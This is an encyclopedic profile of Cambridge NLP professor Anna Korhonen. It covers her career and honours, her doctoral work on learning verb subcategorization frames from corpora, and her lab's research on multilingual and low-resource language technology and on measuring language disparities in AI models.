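# Anna Korhonen, Professor of Natural Language Processing at Cambridge: career, research and public roles

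## Education, posts and honours

Anna Korhonen is a Finnish computer scientist and linguist who holds a chair in Natural Language Processing at Cambridge University. She directs the university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) and co-directs its Language Technology Lab (LTL) and Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). She also sits on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. She first built programs that learn the grammar of verbs from text, then extended language technology to more languages, and now works on human-centred AI, by which she means AI that supports people and reflects their values.

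Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that makes machines analyse, produce and use human language. Much of Korhonen's career concerns two resources used in NLP, corpora and lexicons. A corpus is a large collection of text used to study a language or train a system. A lexicon is a dictionary for computer programs, and it records how each word behaves.

*Subcategorization acquisition* (Korhonen, 2002), the published version of Korhonen's doctoral thesis, explained why a linguist had a good way into computing around 2000. Early NLP researchers had mostly worked on small "toy" tasks and could treat the lexicon as a side issue. By the time she was writing, researchers wanted systems that could handle large amounts of ordinary text, and such systems needed detailed information about a great many words. Linguists had meanwhile come to put more of their description of a language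 into the lexicon, including its regular patterns as well as its oddities. Both groups therefore wanted large, explicit lexicons, which were hard to obtain. Writing one by hand took years, and converting an existing electronic dictionary worked badly because it had been written for people. Hand-made lexicons also had gaps and mistakes that software could hardly detect, and continually adding new words cost money.

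The alternative was to have a program extract the information from a corpus. This also showed how often a word behaves in a given way, which the older resources did not record, and researchers could repeat it for the language of a particular field. Building such a program takes statistics, but someone also has to decide what it should look for and judge whether it has found it. A linguist is well placed to do both.

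### From Helsinki to a Cambridge chair

According to Academia Europaea's *Anna Korhonen* (2025), Korhonen studied linguistics as an undergraduate at the University of Helsinki and took an MA in the subject at the University of Reading. She then took an MPhil in Computer Speech and Language Processing at Cambridge's Department of Engineering.

Korhonen did her PhD in computer science at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, as a member of Trinity Hall. Ted Briscoe, a computational linguist at the Laboratory, supervised her. Her thesis is about how a program can learn from text the patterns of phrases that each verb takes. In the acknowledgements she credits Briscoe with suggesting this line of research, and thanks him and John Carroll for the use of their existing system. Trinity Hall, the Computer Laboratory, the Cambridge European Trust and the Finnish government funded her. She submitted the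 thesis in September 2001, and the Laboratory published it as a technical report in February 2002. Academia Europaea's biography dates the doctorate more than thirty years too early, an evident slip given the dates in the thesis.

Korhonen stayed on at Cambridge as a research associate from 2001 to 2003, according to Academia Europaea's list of her posts. Her mailing-list announcement of November 2002, *Evaluation resources for English subcategorization acquisition systems*, offered researchers elsewhere free test data and scoring software so that they could compare their own systems with the Cambridge one. She signed it from the Laboratory's Natural Language and Information Processing Group.

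She then held two research posts abroad. The first, in 2004 and 2005, was in the Department of Computer and Information Science at the University of Pennsylvania. The second was at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, on a postdoctoral fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public research funder. Academia Europaea dates this fellowship to 2004–2005 in its list of her honours but to 2005 alone in its list of her posts. Both may be right if the award came in 2004 and she started work in Tokyo the following year.

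In 2005 she returned to Cambridge, first as a senior research associate and then as a Royal Society University Research Fellow, a position she held until 2014. The fellowships, awarded by the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences, pay early-career scientists' salaries at a university for several years. Fellows choose their own research problems, whereas research associates normally work on projects for which someone else has won the funding. They also have far less teaching and administration than lecturers.

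Korhonen held the fellowship for nine years. It was in both Computer Science and Linguistics, according to her University of Cambridge faculty profile, *Professor Anna Korhonen*. It's hard to say how much of her output dates from those years. An older biography from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, also titled *Professor Anna Korhonen*, credits her with more than 100 research articles, three edited books and a leading part in over twenty projects with British or European Union funding. By 2025 Academia Europaea put the number of papers above 250.

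Cambridge made her Reader in Computational Linguistics, then the rank just below professor, in 2014. She has co-directed the LTL since 2015 and became a professor in 2017. *Senior Academic Promotions, 1 October 2017 exercise* (2017), published in the university's official journal, the Cambridge University Reporter, lists her among that year's 42 promotions to professor. It gives her title as Professor of Computational Linguistics, whereas most later accounts give Professor of Natural Language Processing. The two fields largely overlap, though "computational linguistics" leans towards the study of language and "natural language processing" towards building working systems. Korhonen used the original title herself in *User:Anna Korhonen*, an older biography on a wiki for computational linguists. The present title was in use by 2022 at the latest, since it appears in ELLIS Cambridge's *Anna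 Korhonen*, a short profile from her time on the executive of her professional association, a term that ended in 2022.

The same notice lists her chair under the School of Arts and Humanities, next to new professors of ancient philosophy and of the history of the Maghrib. It lists Simone Teufel, who became Professor of Language and Information on the same day, under the School of Technology. Korhonen's doctorate was in computer science, but she became a professor in what is now the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics. She is also a Senior Research Fellow of Churchill College. She became director of CHIA in 2022 and co-director of ITH in 2024.

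### Honours

Korhonen was one of five new Fellows named in 2023 by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the international society for people who work on language and computation. The honour is selective, as University of Cambridge's *Professor Anna Korhonen Elected to Fellowship of Association for Computational Linguistics* put the membership at nearly 7,000. In *ACL Fellows 2023*, Zhao (2023), the association's secretary, cited her "significant contributions to lexical acquisition, multilingual and low resource NLP", then socially beneficial applications and her services to the ACL community. This follows the order of her career fairly closely. Lexical acquisition, the subject of her thesis, is the automatic building of lexicons from text, and a low-resource language is one with little digital text or annotated data from which systems can learn.

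Academia Europaea, a pan-European academy that covers the sciences and the humanities, elected Korhonen in 2025. Its *Elected members 2025* (2025) lists her in the informatics section without an individual citation. On the selection, it reports only that on 15 April the trustees agreed to invite 329 scholars after peer review of the nominations.

The British Academy (2026), the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, announced her election as a Fellow on 17 July 2026. It gave the same general reason for electing all 92 new Fellows, their outstanding contributions to the humanities and social sciences. In a statement from the University of Cambridge (2026), her faculty praised her contributions to NLP and AI. CHIA's *Professor Anna Korhonen elected Fellow of the British Academy* (2026) also cited her efforts to bring technical and human-centred disciplines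 together. These are tributes from colleagues, not the Academy's stated reasons for electing her.

*Professor Anna Korhonen FBA*, her British Academy profile, lists her subject as linguistics. Within about fifteen months, one academy had elected her under informatics and another under linguistics. Korhonen noticed the oddity too, writing in her statement to CHIA that, as "an AI scientist", she found recognition from a humanities academy special. In remarks published by the University of Cambridge (2026), she connected this recognition to her view that the biggest questions about AI are human ones.

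Academia Europaea also lists Korhonen as a fellow of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI researchers, from 2019, and of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association from 2024.

Korhonen is a former Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. Several pages, including her faculty profile, present her as a current Fellow, but her Computer Laboratory page, *Professor Anna Korhonen*, already listed the fellowship as past by April 2024. The faculty profile looks like the older of the two, because it omits her 2023 ACL fellowship, which the Computer Laboratory page includes, and also omits ITH.

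### Service to the field

The "services to the ACL community" in her citation began with SIGLEX, the ACL's special interest group on the lexicon, where Korhonen was secretary and then, from 2016 to 2019, president. The group dates from 1991, and its activities include an annual workshop where research teams use shared tasks to test their systems for analysing meaning.

She has also twice co-chaired the programme of a major conference, overseeing the selection of papers. This role carries more weight in computing than in most of the humanities, because computing researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals. She and Tim Baldwin chaired the programme of the 2013 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing in Seattle, which drew 823 submissions according to ACL's *2014Q3 Reports* (2014). In 2019 she filled the same role at the ACL's annual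 meeting in Florence, where ACL's *2019Q1 Reports* (2019) lists David Traum of the University of Southern California as her co-chair.

On their blog for ACL 2019, the two chairs reported 2,906 submissions, up from 1,544 the year before, and said the field was running short of experienced reviewers. They recruited 46 senior area chairs and 184 area chairs, so that each area chair had only about fifteen papers to look after, and they shortened the review form. They also abolished two customary steps, bidding and the author response. Bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review, took days, and the chairs worried that people picked papers they liked rather than papers they were qualified to judge. The author response lets authors answer their reviewers before the decision. The chairs thought it took up everyone's time and seldom had much effect, and they cited a study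 by Yang Gao and colleagues of the previous year's conference.

The chairs had meant to replace bidding with software that matches papers to reviewers, but the software needed fuller reviewer profiles than they had, so the senior area chairs did most of the matching by hand. Dropping the author response also meant that authors could not point out reviewers' mistakes. The chairs acknowledged the problems with the software, but argued that the main problem was the timetable. Submissions had grown tenfold since 1999, yet reviewing still had to fit into two months, and they suggested allowing three to four. They accepted 660 papers, or 22.7 percent, a rate close to those of the two previous years.

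Later in 2019, ACL members elected her to the association's executive committee (Zhao, 2019, *ACL 2019 Election Results*), where she served as a member at large from January 2020 until 2022. She has been an action editor of the association's *Transactions*, handling the review of papers, and has sat on the editorial boards of *Computational Linguistics* and *Linguistic Issues in Language Technology*. Academia Europaea lists her advisory work outside the ACL for the University of Luxembourg's Institute of Advanced Studies (since 2020), a Danish science funding panel (since 2021) and the ADAPT research centre in Ireland (since 2023).

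Korhonen is chair-elect of the association's European chapter, the EACL. ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025) lists her in that role in February 2025. As of early December 2026, the chair is still Preslav Nakov, whose term the ACL gives as 2025–2026. Judging by Nakov's timetable, she will probably take over on 1 January 2027. EACL's *News regarding the European Chapter of ACL* (2022) has Nakov starting as chair-elect on 1 January 2023, and the ACL (2024) announced that Nakov would join its executive as EACL chair on 1 January 2025. Tahmasebi (2026), the EACL's secretary, told members that the nominating committee had put forward Malvina Nissim of the University of Groningen as the next chair-elect.

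## Doctoral research: learning how verbs behave from text

English speakers can say "Sam put the book on the table" but not "Sam put the book" or "Sam put on the table". The verb "put" needs both an object and a phrase that gives a place. "Die" takes no object, and "wonder", unlike "kill", can take a clause beginning with "whether". Linguists call this subcategorization, because verbs fall into subcategories according to the phrases they require or allow. Each pattern of phrases is a subcategorization frame. "Put the book on the table" and "flew the plane to Rome" share a frame, an object followed by a prepositional phrase. Most verbs have several frames and occur in some far more often than others.

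A frame includes only the phrases that belong to the verb. In "Sam put the book on the table yesterday", the word "yesterday" could go with almost any verb, so it isn't part of the frame. Linguists disagree about which phrases belong to the verb, and programs that collect frames from text often misclassify them.

### Why parsers needed frames

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In her thesis, Korhonen gives the examples "He looked up the word" and "He looked up the hill". The two sentences have the same parts of speech in the same order, but "up" goes with the verb in the first and with "the hill" in the second. The parser she describes had no information about individual words, so it could not reliably choose between the two structures. A lexicon of frames narrows the choice, and frequencies help further because statistical parsers rank possible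 structures by probability.

To show how large the gaps in existing lexicons were, Korhonen cites a comparison of two of them, ANLT and COMLEX, with a manual analysis of how words behave. About 95 percent of the frames in each lexicon were right, but ANLT lacked 24 percent of the frames in the manual analysis and COMLEX lacked 15 percent. Many of the missing frames were quite ordinary. For example, neither lexicon covered the one in "It seemed as though Sandy would divorce". A single set of frequencies would also not have suited every kind of text, because a verb's senses can have different frames and be more common in some texts than others. "Charge" usually refers to billing in newswire but often means attacking in a more mixed corpus, and these two senses have different frames.

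Korhonen therefore started from a program that collected frames from text, which John Carroll and her supervisor, Ted Briscoe, had described in 1997. The first such program, from the early 1990s, covered only six frames, while Briscoe and Carroll's distinguished 161. Their program labels each word with its part of speech, reduces it to its dictionary form and parses the sentence. It then extracts the phrases around the verb and matches them to a known frame, discarding the roughly 15 percent of patterns that fit none. Because the parser makes many mistakes, the matches are only candidates, and a final step, the filter, selects which ones go into the lexicon. Earlier researchers had found the filter to be the weakest part of such programs, and Korhonen concentrated on it.

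### Why the filters failed

The usual filter was a binomial hypothesis test. Suppose that a verb occurs n times and that the program proposes a certain frame for m of those occurrences. The test starts from the assumption that the verb does not take this frame at all and that every proposal is a mistake, with probability p each time. The probability of m or more such mistakes is

P(m or more) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n,

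where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k occurrences out of n. If the result is 0.05 or less, mistakes alone are an unlikely explanation, and the filter accepts the frame.

Much depends on p, which Briscoe and Carroll estimated by multiplying the share of verbs in a dictionary that lack the frame by the share of all patterns in a sample of text that seem to show it. If a tenth of verbs take a frame and half of all patterns seem to show it, p is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

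*Statistical Filtering and Subcategorization Frame Acquisition* (Korhonen, Gorrell and McCarthy, 2000) compared this filter with two others. One was a log-likelihood ratio test, which compares how often a frame occurs with the verb and with all other verbs. In theory it should have coped better with rare frames. The other rejected any frame that appeared in less than 2% of the verb's occurrences, without a statistical test. The researchers had chosen that threshold using separate training data.

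They tried the filters on 14 verbs, including "ask", "believe" and "give", with an average of 3,000 sentences for each verb from 10 million words of the British National Corpus. To score the results they used a manual analysis of about 300 occurrences of each verb in other corpora. Precision is the share of accepted frames that are right, and recall is the share of right frames that the program accepts. The F measure combines them:

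F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is low if either of the two is low, so a program can't get a good score by accepting everything or by accepting only the safest cases.

| Filter | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency threshold | 74.8 | 57.8 | 65.2 |
| Binomial test | 50.3 | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| Log-likelihood test | 42.3 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| No filter | 24.3 | 83.5 | 37.6 |

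The crudest filter easily performed best, but it did so by rejecting rare frames. According to the counts in Korhonen's thesis, it accepted 92 correct frames, all with a relative frequency above 0.01, and missed all 61 correct frames below that level. The binomial test found 15 of those 61 but also accepted 60 incorrect ones. Oddly, both statistical tests did better with 1,000 sentences per verb than with 3,000, although a sound test should become more reliable with more data.

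Korhonen gives two reasons for the failure. The first is that frames roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second most common frame turns up about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. Each verb therefore has a few very common frames and many rare ones, and even a large corpus contains few examples of the rare ones. She thought it possible that no single test would work well for both common and rare frames.

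The second reason is that both tests relied on the assumption that a verb would resemble verbs in general, which can be badly wrong. "Believe", for example, often takes a sentential complement (a whole clause), as in "I believe that it rained". This frame had a probability of 0.48 for "believe" but only 0.012 for verbs in general. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one comes from occurrences in text and the other from counts of verbs in a dictionary, but that can't explain a fortyfold gap. Across the 14 verbs, the ranking of a verb's frames had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the ranking for all verbs, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

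Because of this false assumption, the tests required too much evidence for frames that were common among verbs in general, so they rejected these frames for verbs that took them. For frames that were rare in general, the tests required so little evidence that a few parsing mistakes could make them accept a frame the verb didn't take.

### Borrowing from verbs with similar meanings

When researchers have too little data on a word, they often use a back-off estimate, a probability borrowed from a wider group of words. Korhonen's results showed that all verbs together were the wrong group to borrow from, so she proposed using only verbs with similar meanings.

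For this she drew on the linguist Beth Levin, who had argued in 1993 that a verb's meaning largely determines its grammar. Levin grouped verbs by their alternations, which are pairs of frames that express the same event in different ways, such as "Tony broke the window" and "The window broke". Her classification covers more than 3,200 verbs in 48 broad classes, some with subclasses. It applies to particular senses of a verb, but Briscoe and Carroll's program counted all the senses of a word together, so it was not obvious that the classes would still predict the frequencies of frames.

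Korhonen tested this with verbs from five of Levin's classes. She measured how much their frame frequencies differed using the Kullback-Leibler distance,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(frame) · ln [p(frame) / q(frame)],

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The distance of "fly" from "move" was 0.25, and from "sail" it was 0.62. From all verbs together it was 2.13, and from the unrelated verb "agree" 2.27. Over all the verbs she tested, the average distance was 0.65 from a more general verb in the same class and 1.59 from verbs in general.

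She also tried grouping verbs by grammar alone, putting together those with the same frames in the ANLT dictionary. This helped much less, with an average distance of 0.79 within a group, compared with 0.98 from all verbs. Gaps in the dictionary may have contributed, since only 4 of the 16 verbs tested occurred in the corpus with exactly the frames it listed. Korhonen (2000) summarised these findings in *Using Semantically Motivated Estimates to Help Subcategorization Acquisition*, at the same Hong Kong conference where her paper with Gorrell and McCarthy appeared.

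Her new filter first assigns each verb to a class. To do this, she linked whole sets of near-synonyms in WordNet, a database of words, to Levin's classes. Each verb gets the class linked to the set that contains its most frequent sense. For example, Levin lists "convey" among both verbs of sending and verbs of saying. Its most frequent sense in WordNet is passing on information, so Korhonen kept it only among the verbs of saying.

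For each class, she then picked four or five typical verbs where she could, analysed about 300 occurrences of each by hand and averaged their frame frequencies. For verbs of motion she used "march", "move", "fly", "slide" and "sail". "Fly" had a plain direct object, as in "fly the plane", in 18.7 percent of its occurrences, but "slide" had one in only 0.9 percent, and the average for the five verbs was 8.1 percent.

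The filter then mixes this average with the verb's own figures, a technique called linear interpolation:

P(frame) = λ₁ · p₁(frame) + λ₂ · p₂(frame), with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

Here p₁ is the frame's share of the verb's own occurrences, p₂ is its share in the class average, and the two λs are weights. Korhonen set the weights for each class on separate training data. The filter then rejects every frame whose mixed probability falls below a threshold, which she also set for each class.

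In an invented example, a motion verb can take a direct object but never does in its 100 occurrences in a corpus. Parsing mistakes make it seem to have another frame three times, and that frame is absent from the class average. Both weights are 0.5 and the threshold is 0.02. The direct object gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.081 = 0.0405, so the filter accepts it. The mistaken frame gets 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.015, so the filter rejects it. Without the class average, the same threshold would have rejected the direct object and accepted the mistaken frame.

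Borrowing can also make results worse, since a verb may differ from the rest of its class. "Place" takes noticeably fewer frames than other verbs of putting, and the new filter gave it some that it doesn't have. Verbs of beginning and ending made a poor class, because "begin" and "start" often take sentential complements while "end" and "complete" never do. But in a first trial with 60 verbs, results improved for eight of the ten classes and worsened for only two of the 51 verbs in those eight.

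As a control in the same trial, Korhonen repeated the mixing procedure with an average over all verbs in place of the class averages. The F measure was 77.1 with the class averages, 70.1 with a plain threshold and no borrowing, and 67.6 with the average over all verbs. Borrowing from all verbs was worse than not borrowing, which strongly supports her diagnosis.

### How well the new filter worked

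For the main evaluation, Korhonen used 45 verbs and 20 million words of the British National Corpus, with about 1,000 sentences per verb. The new filter reached an F measure of 78.4, against 52.2 for the binomial test and 60.6 for the plain threshold. Nearly all of the gain over the threshold was in recall, which rose from 47.2 to 71.2 percent, while precision rose only from 84.5 to 87.1. Before the mixing, the program's proposals lacked 75 correct frames, and afterwards they lacked only four. When a test verb had contributed to its own class average, she recalculated the average without it to avoid testing the verb on its own data.

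She also tried a simpler way to account for unseen frames, adding one to the count of every possible frame, which gave an F measure of 64.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from the verb classes.

There is less evidence for individual classes, because seven of the 18 in the evaluation had just one test verb. The new filter lowered the F measure for one of these verbs, "distinguish", from 66.0 to 62.0. The average for its class excluded "distinguish" and was based on only "tear" and "detach", which have far fewer frames. Giving each verb a single class also caused problems. The four frames still missing at the end belonged to "agree" and "bring", and they involved senses that the verbs used to compute the class averages do not have.

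The method was also not fully automatic. It gave 140 verbs a class, but 106 of them were in a version of Levin's index that Korhonen had checked by hand. Of the other 34, only "locate" was misclassified, as a verb of changing possession. That is a good result, but a person made the final choice of class in doubtful cases. Another 334 verbs in her wider test set had no class yet. She estimated that about 50 classes would cover the whole vocabulary. At four or five verbs per class, this would mean analysing 1,200 to 1,500 sentences per class by hand, which is a lot of work for a method meant to replace manual lexicon-building, though much less than writing the lexicon itself.

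The most disappointing result was that the lexicons barely improved a parser. She tested it on 500 sentences, scoring how well it identified grammatical relations such as subject and object. Its F measure was 76.03 without a lexicon and 76.76 with her best one. With the lexicon made using the plain threshold, it was 76.72, so a lead of nearly 18 points between the two lexicons had almost disappeared.

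The effect was larger on complements, the phrases after the verb that frames describe. Precision on these rose from 63.28 to 71.10 percent, but recall fell from 79.90 to 75.05 percent, meaning the parser missed more of the real complements. In "They found deep pessimism in them", the parser without a lexicon wrongly treated "in them" as a phrase that "found" requires, but with the lexicon it got this right.

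Korhonen looked for the reason in the test sentences. Among the verbs she could check, 77 percent of occurrences had one of the verb's three most common frames, and even the binomial test nearly always identified those correctly. She concluded that a fair comparison would need sentences with more of the rarer frames. That is reasonable for judging which lexicon is better, but her results suggest that the rare frames helped little in parsing ordinary text.

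### After neural language models

Neural language models later did much of what such lexicons were meant to do. They learn from raw text, typically by predicting words, and don't have to be given a list of frames or a set of verb classes. They represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Words used in similar ways tend to get similar embeddings, so what a model learns about a common verb can carry over to a rare one. Korhonen's class averages served much the same purpose, but she had to choose the verbs and analyse the sentences herself.

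Researchers have since used Levin's alternations to test what these models learn about verbs. *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings* (2018) describes classifiers that predict from a verb's embedding which frames it can take. The embeddings contained this information for the five alternations studied, but unevenly, and the predictions correlated strongly with human judgements for only a few frames. *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) used Levin's example frames to study how BERT, an influential language model from Google, generalises the grammar of verbs new to it.

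*Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations* (Yi, Bruno and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2018 experiments to BERT and three related models, in which a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it. These embeddings did better than fixed ones, and the classifiers were highly accurate for most of Levin's alternation classes. The embeddings therefore contain information about these classes, but the experiments don't show that the models rely on it when they process a sentence. Unlike Korhonen's program, this method also doesn't produce a list of each verb's frames and their frequencies that a linguist can read and correct.

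## The Language Technology Lab: grants, collaborators and work across languages

Neural models learn from text, so they work best in languages that have plenty of it, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have very little. Much of Korhonen's work at the Language Technology Lab (LTL) concerns this gap. She and her colleagues first tried to transfer knowledge about words from one language to another, and more recently have measured how unevenly AI serves speakers of different languages.

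The LTL is a team of NLP researchers in a humanities faculty, and the University of Cambridge lists it at the English Faculty Building. Korhonen runs it with Nigel Collier, also a Professor of Natural Language Processing. He came to Cambridge in 2015, the year she became co-director. Before that, he had led the NLP group at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo for twelve years, and was there when Korhonen held her postdoctoral fellowship.

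Korhonen's part of the lab had about twenty people in late 2024. Her *Team* page from around that time lists eight research students, six researchers and six associated doctoral students from the ELLIS network, who are at German and British universities. The researchers include a sociologist, Anna Barford, and a computational social scientist, Giulia Occhini.

Ivan Vulić, who works on embeddings, multilingual NLP and dialogue systems, has co-written much of the lab's research across languages. Since 2022 Vulić has held a Royal Society University Research Fellowship, as Korhonen once did, for a project on inclusive and sustainable language technology. An early list of the lab's members, the University of Cambridge's *Academic staff*, includes Vulić as a postdoctoral researcher and Felix Hill and Roi Reichart as associated members. Reichart, now at the Technion in Israel, was still publishing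 with Korhonen in 2026.

### The main grants

Four awards cover most of the period since Korhonen returned to Cambridge in 2005. Three came from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research.

| Project | Years | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Developing Lexical Resources for Natural Language Processing Applications | 2005–2014 | Royal Society University Research Fellowship |
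| LEXICAL: Lexical Acquisition Across Languages | 2015–2021 | ERC Consolidator Grant |
| MultiConvAI: Enabling Multilingual Conversational AI | 2021–2022 | ERC Proof of Concept grant |
| EQUATE: Towards Globally Equitable Language Technologies | 2023–2028 | ERC Advanced Grant, paid by UK Research and Innovation |

With LEXICAL, Korhonen took the subject of her thesis beyond English. Methods for transferring information between languages mostly relied on texts paired with their translations, which are scarce for many languages. Her team planned to use what linguists know about how languages resemble one another. In 2017, for example, Vulić, Nikola Mrkšić and Korhonen published a method for transferring English verb classes to other languages.

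According to the project's last report (*Lexical Acquisition Across Languages*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results), the team developed embeddings that capture verb classes, the phrases a verb takes and the kinds of noun it tends to occur with. The team also reported using similarities between languages to guide the learning, and handling words absent from the training text. The report calls the work "ground-breaking" but gives no figures, so the published papers are better evidence of how well the methods worked.

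MultiConvAI was much smaller. DevelopmentAid's *Enabling Multilingual Conversational AI* (2021) puts it at €150,000 for the eighteen months to June 2022. The ERC gives Proof of Concept grants to researchers who already have one of its larger awards, to explore practical uses of their results. MultiConvAI explored uses in dialogue systems, which help people book a table or find a train by conversation.

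EQUATE is the largest of the four grants for which a sum is available, worth €2.5 million over five years according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Anna Korhonen awarded ERC Advanced Grant*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a British agency, pays for it because of Brexit. The United Kingdom did not join Horizon Europe, the EU programme that funds the ERC, until January 2024. Before then, researchers could win ERC grants but not take up the EU's money at a British university, so the government guaranteed equivalent funding through UKRI. This is why Korhonen's recent papers acknowledge a "UKRI Frontier grant".

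Other funders have included Google, the language-teaching company Education First and the Medical Research Council. Korhonen is also involved in a UKRI project on support for people with dementia, which runs until 2028.

### Text mining for cancer research

Some of these other grants paid for text mining, the automatic extraction of information from many documents. To judge whether a chemical causes cancer, risk assessors have to review scattered studies of people, animals and cells. Korhonen's team worked with risk assessors to build CRAB, a tool that collects abstracts about a chemical and sorts them by the kind of evidence and by how the chemical might cause cancer. The developers found the sorting highly accurate and used the tool in several case studies.

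LION, which the Medical Research Council funded from 2015 to 2018, searches for links that no single paper reports. If some papers connect a chemical with a protein and others connect that protein with a tumour, the program can propose a link between the chemical and the tumour. The proposed link is only a hypothesis, which a biologist can test in the laboratory. In the developers' tests, LION ranked relevant concepts high among the candidates.

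### From pairs of words to conversations

Researchers often test word embeddings by asking people how similar two words are and checking whether the embeddings rank the pairs in the same order. In 2015, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen argued that the usual test sets confused similarity with association. "Clothes" and "closet" are closely associated but name different things, whereas "coast" and "shore" name nearly the same thing. A model that learns from neighbouring words easily mixes up the two relations. That could matter in practice, since a dialogue system should not treat "cheap" and "expensive" as interchangeable just because they appear in the same sentences.

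Their test, SimLex-999, has 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives, which people rated for similarity alone. Models had already matched the level of human agreement on some older tests, but the best models of 2015 fell well short of it on SimLex-999. Researchers have since moved from comparing single words to testing models on whole sentences and tasks, so those scores are now dated.

Multi-SimLex (2020), which Vulić and Korhonen worked on with a large group of colleagues, extended the idea to 12 languages, including Welsh and Kiswahili. It has 1,888 pairs in each language. The pairs express the same concepts in every language, so researchers can also compare words across languages, with 66 further test sets, one for each pair of languages.

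With Multi3WOZ (2023), the lab moved on to conversations. Many earlier dialogue collections in other languages were translated from English and kept English phrasing and settings. Multi3WOZ has corresponding conversations in four languages, adapted to each culture, so researchers can train a system in each language and compare the results fairly. The developers also published baseline scores, but the models they used are now several generations old. The dataset's design remains useful because a system that does well on translated English may still fail on what people actually say.

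### Measuring the gap between languages

Scores are hard to compare across languages because different tests cover different languages. A language that appears only in an easy test will seem well served. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) gives the example of Haitian Creole, which ranked tenth of 53 languages by average score. The only test that included it was XCOPA, which was easy for the models and which Korhonen's own group had helped to make. When the researchers adjusted for the test's difficulty, Haitian Creole fell to 34th.

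Their method separates the influences on each score with a statistical model:

score = μ + α(language) + β(task) + u(model) + error

Here μ is a baseline, α is the effect of the language, β is the effect of the task and u is the effect of the AI model. Hu and colleagues leave out u and the error to get the expected score of a typical model on that task in that language, which they call the performance potential. They then divide each model's score by this potential. If the potential is 60 and a model scores 66, its ratio is 1.1.

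The average of a model's ratios shows how good it is overall. Hu and colleagues measure how uneven it is by dividing the standard deviation of the ratios by their average. They consider a model fair if it lets every language reach its potential. This is a modest standard, because the potential of a neglected language is low. Requiring equal scores in every language would be stricter, but they think this is often unrealistic while languages differ so much in digital resources.

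They applied the method to 1,364 published scores from the MEGA benchmark, covering 11 datasets and 13 models or variants of models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average ratio (higher is better) | Unevenness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TuLRv6-XXL | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| mT5-Base | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| XGLM | 0.73 | 0.10 |
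| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, performed better and more evenly across languages with each generation. But GPT-4 performed less evenly than mBERT and mT5-Base, two smaller models that developers train further for each task. Hu and colleagues conclude that a model that performs better isn't necessarily fairer.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison between GPT-4 and mT5-Base is weak evidence for it. The measure of unevenness covers tasks as well as languages, so a model that is good at some tasks and poor at others looks unfair even if it does equally well in every language. GPT-4 is less even overall, but the two models are almost identical on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Both average 75.4 percent and range from about 68 percent in Urdu to about 85 percent in English.

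XGLM performed very evenly across languages, but this matters little because it performed poorly in all of them. On XNLI, it scored between 43 and 53 percent in every language, where guessing would get about 33 percent.

The language ranking also has some odd results. Dutch comes first, ahead of English, and Japanese comes 49th, just below Quechua, despite having far more digital text. This is probably because the formula simply adds the effects of language and task, so it can't account for a task that is unusually hard in one language. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they kept the formula simple because many benchmarks publish only averages across languages. They ask researchers to release the scores for each language.

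Even so, the ranking is fairly stable. It correlated at 0.87 with a ranking from a second benchmark, over 50 shared languages, and at 0.79 with one from a benchmark of images and text, over 29. Removing the ten most extreme scores changed little. The errors did not meet two of the method's statistical assumptions, which makes it riskier to generalise to other models. All the models in the case study are also old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the rankings. The researchers did not test whether a higher score means that speakers of the language get more use out of the system.

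### Which languages developers neglect

Benchmarks cover only a small fraction of the world's languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii et al., 2026) covers 6,003 of them by counting AI models and datasets on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share both. Korhonen is the last of the 13 co-authors, who include Vulić and Reichart. CHIA (2026) presents the study as part of the EQUATE project.

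The researchers compared snapshots of the site from each December between 2020 and 2025. When they ranked languages by number of models, the count fell roughly as 1/rank^α. This pattern is related to Zipf's law, which was also why Korhonen had so few examples of rare verb frames. Among the top languages α was 0.89, so doubling the rank left a little over half as many models. Beyond about rank 116 α was 1.69, and doubling the rank left less than a third. Nearly all the languages ranked higher than that are official languages of states or international bodies.

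English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages have equal shares and 1 when one language has everything, was 0.910. It rose to 0.966 when the researchers counted only models and datasets made for a single language.

Among languages that have any models, the number of speakers accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. European languages, even dead ones such as Latin, have many models relative to their number of speakers, while the neglected languages with more than a million speakers are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. A country's wealth does not guarantee coverage either, since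 many indigenous languages of the United States and Australia have no models.

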